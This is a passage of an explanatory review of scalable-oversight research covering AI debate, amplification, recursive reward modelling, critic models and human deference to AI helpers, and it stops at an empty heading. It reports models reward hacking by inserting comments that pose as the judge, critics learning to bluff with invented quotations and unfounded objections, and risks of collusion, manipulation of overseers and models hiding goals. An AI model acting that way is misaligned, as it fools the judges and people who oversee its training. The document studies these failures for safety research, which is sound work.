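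This experiment comes closer to testing whether honesty gives a debater an advantage, because equally capable debaters defended a truth and a falsehood for the same number of turns. The truth won somewhat more often, though about four in ten judges still chose the false statement. But developers train Claude to be truthful, so it may not have defended the falsehoods as well as it could, and a model trained only to win might defend them better. Carro and others had earlier found that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. In this experiment, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because two models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

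Debate did not reliably help AI judges. Among judges that were not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the AI judges had probably learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little. When instructed to hold a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Judges were told both to keep the belief and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so these figures partly measure how each model resolves that conflict.

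Carro and colleagues got the study's best result by combining several human judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, though this came from reanalysing data from the other conditions, not from a separate experiment. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help the human judges further. It made panels of identical AI judges worse when they had to reach a consensus, with accuracy falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels of identical AI judges without a consensus rule, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer.

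### Letting the debaters change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared standard debate with a collaborative alternative. It used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the standard debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the alternative, the models looked for the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

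The weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after this collaborative process, 49.2% after a debate and 19.6% on their own. The judge in a debate was choosing between two answers, one of which was correct, so a coin toss would have done about as well, and the debates gave the right answer no visible advantage. The debater with the wrong answer was not lying, since it had reached that answer by itself. Debate did better with stronger judges, slightly beating the collaborative method in a follow-up test with one of the two pairs of models.

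Two simpler methods also did well. Judges who read independent arguments from both models, which did not respond to each other, were right 57.0% of the time. The stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time by itself, so a judge who always deferred to it would have beaten both debate and collaboration. On Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks, however, a second independent adviser did worse than a critic, possibly because a critic can point to an input on which the program fails, and the judge can check it. A judge who lacks the background for an expert-level science question may have nothing comparable to check.

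The collaborative process hardly used the judge. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from both models agreeing on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason reliably and follow their instructions, and under that assumption cooperation can beat competition. But a dishonest pair could agree on a false answer, and almost nothing in this set-up would stop that answer from becoming final.

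### Using debate as a training signal

All of these 2026 experiments ran debates between finished models and did not train them on the judge's verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the QuALITY questions and raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade did not produce a similar gain. But the researchers assigned each debater its answer, which was wrong half of the time, so the experiment could show that practised debaters inform a judge better, but not that training makes a model choose the true answer. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) instead used debates to improve the supervisor, training a weak model with the help of arguments between two stronger ones.

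In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and let it choose its own answers. The model wrote a solution as Alice and then a critique, with a strict word limit, as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

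For comparison, they trained Alice on the judge's votes without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell because she had learned to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. One trick was to insert comments that posed as the judge or as Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

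With Bob in the game, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers' statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. Staying near the peak is more valuable, because without an answer key developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

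Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the blog post with the same title as the paper). But an opponent that learns alongside Alice can adapt to her tricks. In some further runs that support this, Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not learn and got results no better than without a critic. Gould and colleagues (2026), who approximated training by generating many outputs and keeping the best, found that adding a critic helped but that optimising it added little. The two results may conflict only because the methods differ, since training can produce behaviour that the model almost never shows and that selecting among existing outputs would therefore miss.

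Alice's results are the best evidence so far that honesty has an advantage under training pressure. On this task, solving the problem correctly remained a good way for her to earn reward, even against an opponent trained to defeat her. But unlike in the theory, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. So even after Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself, which is harder than confirming the flaw.

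### Critics who learn to fool the judge

Training did not reward Bob for honesty. One version of his instructions was to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did so, but by the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved the same way when instructed only to make the strongest case against Alice. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

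Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, because users would see only Alice's first answer and never Bob's critique. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, and say that he may lie. Debate can tolerate a lying critic if correct solutions still survive his attacks more often than incorrect ones do, which is a weaker requirement than the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

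Even this weaker requirement depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour long arguments. His critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

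Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a separate experiment on mathematics. Their proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model was already close to the ceiling on these problems, which is probably why the researchers weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Debate can therefore improve the answers even as the judge's verdicts get worse. That may be acceptable if only the answers matter, but researchers can't then use the verdicts to tell whether training is working.

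When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff. He invented quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and used capitals for emphasis. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more accurate and brought Alice's own accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. An extra reply made no difference with the normal judge. A rebuttal may add little when the critic is sincere, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but help more when the critic makes things up.

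Kenton and colleagues also tested whether knowing the truth helps a critic to persuade. In one run, they rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's answers correctly, and he learned to do it reasonably well. In another, they rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. Under Elasky and colleagues' explanation, a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones is not enough, because the judge must also be able to use what it learns.

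*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that players trained in prover-estimator debate exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. The theorem still holds, but ordinary training may not bring players to the equilibrium it describes.

### More capable debaters, and debaters with something to hide

In the main training experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, the gap between debater and judge was modest. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself, and debate training brought Alice to 74.7%. Other experiments had larger gaps but did no training. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of Elasky and colleagues' puzzles and its judge only 12.5%, yet debate helped, perhaps because a judge can test a proposed rule against the example grids. The gap was similar on Jiang and colleagues' expert questions, and the judge did no better than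 chance. None of these experiments used debaters so capable that the judge could not follow their arguments at all. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and debaters were similar models with similar training, so a person supervising a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

Every task also had an answer that the researchers could look up or check by machine. They needed this to measure accuracy, but it excluded the hard-to-supervise tasks for which developers would most want debate. A judge can expose an invented error in a sum by recalculating it, but may have no similar way to check whether test scenarios resemble a model's real work. The researchers also didn't look for obfuscated arguments, which a critic limited to 150 words has little room to build.

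Kenton and colleagues did instruct some debaters to mislead. They told Alice to give wrong answers, and early in training she did, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then removed the behaviour, both with and without Bob, because correct answers earned more reward. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt doesn't give a model a goal of its own to protect, whereas a scheming model might accept a lower reward to keep its goal.

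The experiments also left out collusion. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to collude, and relying on the competition to keep them from learning to. Debate therefore has to assume that the models are not already motivated to collude when that training begins.

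## When does splitting up a question preserve its answer?

Unlike debate, amplification has no opponent to find mistakes. The person and the copies of the model all work towards one answer, and no copy is rewarded for exposing another copy's error. The quality of the result therefore depends on how the person splits the question and combines the answers. If that process has a systematic error, the next model learns it, because amplification has no outside measure to correct it.

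### One round of amplification

One of the five toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 involves a permutation of 64 items, a table that sends each item to some item and no two to the same one. The model is given the table and has to work out where an item ends up after, say, 13 applications. A hand-written algorithm plays the person's part and splits this into three subquestions: where the item is after six applications, where it is after six more, and where one last application takes it. Copies of the model answer the first two. The third is a simple look-up, and the algorithm always receives the correct answer to it.

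Four processes run side by side:

1. The person (here, the algorithm) answers questions with help from the current model, and the system keeps a record of every subquestion and conclusion.
2. A second model, the human predictor, learns from these records to ask and conclude what the person would.
3. The predictor takes the person's place and answers many more questions, again with copies of the current model.
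4. The main model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

At first the model answers at random, so the team gets only the easiest questions right, which have two or three applications and need only look-ups. Once the model has learned these, the team can answer questions with four to seven applications, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 splits per task demonstrated by the algorithm, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So a model can learn from a target it helps to produce, and learning how to split a task can take far fewer examples than learning the task itself.

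At each level, the team was slightly less accurate than the model one level down, because it needed several of the model's answers to be correct at once. The model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated.

These experiments left out most of what could go wrong with a real question. The algorithm already had a good way to split each task, the look-ups were never wrong, and every question had one right answer.

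### What a good split requires

Christiano and colleagues' example of a real task is comparing two designs for a public transport system. A person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost then splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh costs now against costs later, which is partly a value judgment. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such judgments from how the person combines the answers.

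A decomposition is faithful if it leads to the answer that a careful treatment of the whole question would give. That takes five things, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. A suitable decomposition exists.
2. The person can find it, for the main question and for every subquestion below it.
3. The answers to the subquestions are correct, and none of them manipulates the person who reads it.
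4. Combining the answers loses nothing important, including connections between the parts.
5. The model that imitates the team keeps the team's safe behaviour as well as its answers.

Christiano and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the team does somewhat better than a single copy. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies trained only to answer their own question should not have.

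That may be enough for the model to keep improving, but people need more before they can trust its answers. A team can beat a single copy on average and still get one kind of question wrong every time. For example, the transport team might estimate costs better with each round but never ask about noise.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can be split, as the three older proposals assume, into questions that one person can answer correctly. Experts may still disagree about some of the parts, such as how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model is. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

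### How small errors add up

Suppose a person splits a question into three, splits each part into three again, and continues for five levels. This produces 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 leaf questions. If each leaf answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the final answer is right only when all 243 are, the final answer is right with probability 0.99<sup>243</sup>, or about 9%. Somebody also has to split and recombine the 121 questions above the leaves. If each of those also has a 1% chance of going wrong, the probability falls below 3%.

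An obvious remedy is to ask three copies each leaf question and take the majority answer. The vote then goes wrong only when at least two copies err on the same question. If their errors are independent, this happens on about 0.03% of leaf questions, and the final answer is right about 93% of the time. But voting doesn't help if all three copies make the same mistakes. The table shows some cases in between, where each copy still has a 1% error rate but all three err together on some questions.

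| Share of each copy's errors that all three make together | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---:|
| None | 93% |
| One tenth | 74% |
| Half | 29% |
| All | 9% |

Amplification uses copies of one model, so the top row is too optimistic. But requiring every leaf to be right is too strict for some questions, since a conclusion that rests on most of the evidence can be right even if a few leaves are wrong. Training also only approximates the tree, since each round splits a question once and relies on what the model has already learned for the deeper levels.

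Paul Christiano had described the problem in 2016. If a decision draws on ten answers and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the decision goes wrong about 10% of the time, and repeated rounds could make failure almost certain. In his proposed remedy, reliability amplification, three copies discuss a question, each propose an answer, and vote on the proposals. Two sound copies can outvote a bad one, provided they recognise a good proposal more often than chance.

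This is harder than ordinary majority voting because many questions have more than one acceptable answer. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, since a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the others. And voting increases the error rate on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If three copies each have a 60% chance of error on a yes-or-no question, and err independently, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

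*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) shows how well voting can work under good conditions. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, discarded responses that showed warning signs, and repeated each step until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system completed the task without an error.

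If a model has an independent 1% chance of error each time it answers, sampling answers until one leads by four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million. A run of a million moves then succeeds about 99% of the time, so random errors need not ruin even a very long chain of work. But the puzzle has a known solution method, each position on the shortest route has one correct next move, and an agent can make that move without knowing the rest of the solution. A faithful decomposition was therefore available from the start, and Meyerson and colleagues tested whether a system could carry it out reliably.

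Combining the answers can go wrong even when each answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that support the claim that a new agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading, and the claim fails only if all ten are misleading. If the papers' errors were independent, the risk would be about one in ten million. But if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten papers are misleading if it is, the risk is at least 10%.

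A copy that assesses one of the papers can report its uncertainty accurately but have no way to notice that nine others depend on the same theory. Comparing the papers two at a time might not be enough either, because a group of results can depend on each other in ways that don't show up in any single pair. Bowkis and colleagues say no existing scalable oversight scheme deals with this satisfactorily. They suggest testing agents on predictions about sets of linked events, where researchers can later check whether the agents combined the probabilities correctly.

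### Can many short efforts replace a long one?

In amplification, each copy works on a small part of the problem for a short time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that such work can add up to a deep new idea. His post includes Christiano's replies.

He imagines workers who each exist for a single day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that can't be understood without calculus. Each worker could carry out one mechanical step of a larger program, but then the reasoning would be in the program, and no worker would understand it well enough to tell whether it was safe.

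Christiano replied that the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and that experiments on simpler tasks should settle it. He accepted that amplification could do no better than a person thinking for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a serious limit, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

The comments on the post narrow the dispute to how much time each person has. One sceptic thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could plausibly match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match a single week's work. A newcomer with a week can absorb what the others have found and still have time to add something, but nobody can take in enough of the problem in ten minutes.

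A defender of amplification answered that one person doesn't have to hold all the knowledge. If a theory consists of two constraints, one worker can represent the first and another the second, and a third can question both. This works best for knowledge that people can write down. An experienced scientist may also have a trained intuition that responds only to the whole problem, and a team that sees the problem in pieces would have to learn that skill from scratch. Another commenter worried about searches in which a discovery in one branch changes what is worth trying in the others. The team can pass such findings along, but each new worker might spend all the available time catching up.

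Tests with people have given amplification little support. Ought, a non-profit research group, ran experiments on what it called factored cognition. In one of them, programmers took turns working on a coding problem for a few minutes each and left notes for the next person. Critics of amplification cite the results as a failure. But the participants were relative beginners at working this way, so practised teams might do better.

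OpenAI researchers had more success in 2021 with a version of GPT-3 that summarised whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People could check each summary against the text it was made from, without reading the whole book. About one book summary in 20 matched the quality of those written by people, and many of the others read like lists of events. The researchers noted that a detail in an early chapter may become important only later, as in a mystery novel. Because the model summarises the early chapter without the later ones, it may leave out the clue, which is then missing from the text used in later steps.

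In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a defender of amplification predicted that within one or two years, people with moderate training would demonstrate how to split up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation. Two years later the commenter conceded that this had not happened and that progress, even on easier physics questions, was "much slower than I had hoped". The million-step result doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection either. Its agents carried out a recipe that people had understood for more than a century, without having to develop a new idea. Together they look rather like his bureaucracy of clerks, and people can trust the outcome because they understand the recipe.

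### Answers that manipulate the person who reads them

A wrong sub-answer can do more damage than a random error if it influences how the person handles everything else. It might contain a persuasive but unsound argument, or steer the person away from asking a further question. Christiano proposed security amplification in 2016 to make such harmful inputs harder to find. In the version he described, no copy of the model reads a whole message, and each sees only a small piece and answers other copies' queries about it.

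Christiano gives the example of a model that malfunctions whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each copy of the model sees only one word and passes on its meaning, no copy ever reads the phrase. An attacker would have to create a situation in which the copies came up with those words themselves. Similarly, copies that each examine one step of an argument might resist rhetoric that would sway someone reading the whole argument. Christiano later added that this technique could not work by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible.

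A team that reads a text only in fragments is harder to manipulate, because manipulation relies on connections between the parts of the text. But the soundness of an argument and the importance of a clue also depend on those connections, so the team is more likely to misjudge the argument or overlook the clue. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody in the system has an overview therefore applies most strongly to the version that Christiano designed for security.

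The risk also depends on whether the model gains anything from manipulation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that many safety proposals fail if the main system can exploit the helper systems that train or check it, and that it probably can in most cases. The article rates the incentive to do so as high for systems trained on a learned reward and low for systems trained only to imitate. This favours amplification as Christiano and colleagues tested it, in which the model is trained only to predict the team's answer. But they suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the team and training the model to maximise it, which would bring back the incentive to fool the people and models that set the reward.

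### Does the imitator inherit the team's good behaviour?

Yudkowsky argues that if honest, well-meaning workers each perform one step of a program that none of them understands, their good intentions cannot influence what the program does. Explaining why a system made of safe parts is itself safe therefore requires a further assumption.

Christiano agreed that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. His hope rested on the idea that harmful behaviour comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak models that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. This rules out some natural ways of using a team. If the workers generated millions of proposals and kept whichever one other workers approved of most, the search would tend to find proposals that fooled them. Christiano accepted that well-meaning workers could set up such a search, and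 that amplification works only if a team can become more capable without doing so.

They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky found it the most interesting part of the proposal, because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. But imitating something perfectly is often harder than outperforming it. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate a person perfectly would already be extremely powerful, and its developers would need some other way to make it safe.

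Whether imperfect imitation preserves good behaviour depends on the imperfection. Yudkowsky thinks a copy that behaved just like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably be safe. But a copy that human testers merely failed to tell apart from Christiano could have any property they were unable to detect. He compares this to a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals. Tests can easily check whether the program solves the cube, but they cannot show that it does nothing else.

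Christiano replied that he never expected perfect imitation. He relied instead on an overseer more capable than the model in training, with some view of the model's internal workings, and on techniques for finding situations in which the model might behave very badly. He wrote that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

The overseer would be an amplified team of earlier models, so the argument proceeds one generation at a time. A safe team oversees the training of a slightly more capable model, and copies of that model form the next team. The small gap in capability makes oversight easier, but if one team misses a hidden fault, every later overseer will have it.

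Neither the 2018 experiments nor the million-step result tests this. Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks that left little room for hidden behaviour, and Meyerson and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a long task. Christiano and colleagues also expected that a trained model might solve a task completely differently from the team. They saw this as an advantage because solving a problem as a whole is often more efficient than working through its parts. But it also means that someone who checks every subquestion has not checked how the finished model reaches its answers.

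### Who would have asked about the leak?

In the example of the flawed report on deception, the subquestion "Do any of the test scenarios also appear in the training data?" would have exposed the problem. An experienced machine learning researcher would probably ask it, because such leaks are a familiar fault. Someone who split the review into code, statistics and clarity of writing would not ask it, and could receive a correct answer to every subquestion and still approve the report.

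During most of training, the human predictor generates the subquestions. If the people whose work it learned from rarely asked about overlapping data, it will rarely generate questions about it, even if some of those people would have thought to ask in this case.

Once somebody has asked whether test scenarios leaked into the training data, splitting up the search works well. Each copy of the model can search one portion of the data for matching scenarios, and one confirmed match is enough to reveal a leak. If 50 scenarios leaked and the copies overlook one match in ten, they will still find about 45. The errors don't accumulate as they did in the tree of 243 leaf questions, where every answer had to be right. The search is harder if the leaked scenarios have been reworded, because a copy then has to judge whether two texts describe the same test.

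An AI agent might also leak information in ways that experienced people don't think to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a research agent could name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak through channels that a reviewer doesn't know about. In such a case, "no" is a truthful answer to the question about overlapping data, but the low rate of deception is still weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't expect a test.

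A person could add a broader subquestion, such as "Is there any other way the model could have known that this was a test?" Christiano and colleagues include something similar in their transport example, which has a subquestion about any risks or problems with each design. The person then doesn't have to think of every fault. But a copy of the model has to identify the file name as a clue and report it, and if it reports finding nothing, the person can't tell whether there was nothing to find.

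## Must the helper models in recursive reward modelling be aligned?

In recursive reward modelling too, an output may be flawed even if a helper model reports no flaws. The helper may have missed a flaw or withheld it. "The helpers must be aligned" is too vague a condition, because a helper can fail in several ways, some of which have nothing to do with its motives.

### An induction over tasks

Each agent in the chain helps people judge the outputs of a new agent, and people keep giving feedback to the new agent's reward model throughout training. Leike and colleagues point to earlier experiments with Atari games, in which agents learned to exploit a reward model that was no longer being trained. The score the reward model predicted went up while the real score in the game collapsed.

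The helper has a narrower task than the new agent. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the new agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and the helper checks that the experiments were done correctly and that the text matches the results. The helper, too, learned its task from people's judgments, perhaps with the help of a still simpler model.

Leike and colleagues compare the argument for the whole chain to a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for the first whole number and then shows that it carries over from each number to the next. Applied to the agents A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and so on, it has two parts:

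- **Base case:** people can judge A<sub>1</sub>'s task soundly without help, and training on their judgments produces an agent that does the task as intended.
- **Step:** if A<sub>k−1</sub> does its task as intended, people can use its help to judge A<sub>k</sub>'s task soundly, and training on those judgments produces an A<sub>k</sub> that does its task as intended.

The step can fail even if every helper does its job. People have to divide the evaluation into parts that cover everything important, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the division and another look for gaps in it. The helpers' tasks also have to get simpler down the chain, which may not always happen. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of judging a plan to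 deal with climate change, which may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the climate.

A longer chain is also more likely to fail at some level. If each level preserves sound judgment with probability 0.97, given that the level below was sound, ten levels preserve it with probability 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.74. To reach 0.95 over ten levels, each level would need about 0.995. The tasks also get harder, so later levels may be less reliable. If the probability starts at 0.97 and drops by 0.01 per level, the overall probability is about 0.46.

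These figures hold only if the chain never recovers from a bad level. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow or shrink as they pass up the chain. They hope to reduce these errors by using several agents at once or by training agents to look for mistakes.

### Four requirements on a helper

A helper that reviews another model's work has to meet four requirements. The table lists what could cause it to fail each one and whether a person would notice.

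| Requirement | Possible causes of failure | Would a person notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaws | Lack of skill | Seldom, because a missed flaw looks like no flaw |
| Report what it finds | A motive to keep quiet, or inability to explain the problem | Seldom, for the same reason |
| Not invent flaws | Careless mistakes, or a reward for convincing criticism | Often, by checking the claim |
| Not favour the model under evaluation | A motive to help it, or the same blind spots | Only by comparison with known answers or unrelated reviewers |

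Finding flaws depends only on skill, and the helper needs more of it than the person has. Elasky and colleagues found a similar condition for critics in debates. Reporting the flaws depends mainly on the helper's motives. The other two requirements can fail because of either the helper's skill or its motives.

The induction requires helpers to report accurately and candidly on whatever the new agent produces, but they don't have to be aligned in everything they do. A helper with strange goals does no harm here if it always reports the flaws it finds, but a helper that can't find any is useless, however well-meaning it is. Being useful on average isn't enough, because if a helper consistently misses one kind of flaw, training makes that flaw more common. Its reports also have to stay accurate and candid late in training, when the agent may have learned what gets past it.

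A capable helper with the wrong aim can be worse than no helper. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tested this on 100 school mathematics problems by comparing how well an adviser did when arguing for the true answer and when arguing for a false one. The truth had a smaller advantage when the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could talk with the adviser than when the judge decided alone. The experiment was small, and the advisers argued for falsehoods only because the researchers told them to.

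### Critics that find flaws and critics that invent them

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which the writers had deliberately made misleading. People who saw up to eight criticisms written by a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. Their own criticisms were about as likely to be valid with the help (71%) as without it (73%).

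The researchers also tested whether models state all the flaws they know about. They trained the same model to say whether an answer was flawed and to describe the flaw, then used its verdicts and its descriptions separately to choose the better of two answers. On summaries, the verdicts led to better choices, so the model seemed to have relevant knowledge that it did not put into words. The gap was about the same in larger models.

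This isn't evidence that the model was hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues point out that it could have recognised a writer's style and guessed that this writer often makes mistakes, without identifying any particular flaw. On addition and reading-comprehension problems, the written criticisms worked better than the verdicts. But a person who sees only the criticisms may still miss some of the information the model has.

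*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to review computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs, described them, and then rated critiques of those programs. The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust it to make more claims, and it then caught more real bugs but reported more false ones.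 They didn't know which balance would be best for training.

When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own critiques and were about as thorough. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added them, so they were good at removing false claims but did little to make up for what the critic had missed.

McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They didn't train a new coding model on the improved judgments. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases while introducing consistent biases of its own. They also used short programs and did not study complex bugs spread across many lines.

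### When people defer to the helper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI assistant. Involving a person would then add little.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that this depends on what the assistant shows. They asked people to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and people voting in groups judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

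Giving people search results and quotations for the uncertain sentences raised the overall figure to 91.3%. When the assistant also showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. But as people gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks, including spotting models' lies and AI agents' unsafe plans. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions and took the most common answer from three people on each. In one form of assistance, a Claude Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In another, a Gemini model split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

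| Measure | No help | Sonnet's suggestions | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Human accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on questions the model got right but became much less likely to correct its mistakes, which is what a supervisor most needs to do. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

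Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the assistance caused the changes. Their assistants also supplied answers, whereas a critic like CriticGPT supplies objections, and people may question a proposed answer less readily than they check a specific complaint. The findings are still a warning for recursive reward modelling, because its helpers can solve parts of a problem as well as criticise the result.

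### Favouring similar models

A helper might also be too lenient towards a model that resembles it. Earlier work found that language models prefer their own outputs, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that this bias extends to similar models. For every AI judge tested, scores rose with the similarity between the judge and the model under evaluation. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could compare these scores with the models' actual accuracy.

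If a judge makes the same mistakes as a related model, it may find that model's wrong answers plausible even if it has no motive to help. This risk is high in recursive reward modelling because, as Leike and colleagues suggest, all the agents in a chain might share parameters or be copies of one model.

Helpers from different companies would be less similar, but perhaps not by enough. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other (a correlation of 0.60) than with people's errors (0.41). This is a reason to keep people in the chain even when they are no more accurate than the helpers.

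### How far can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

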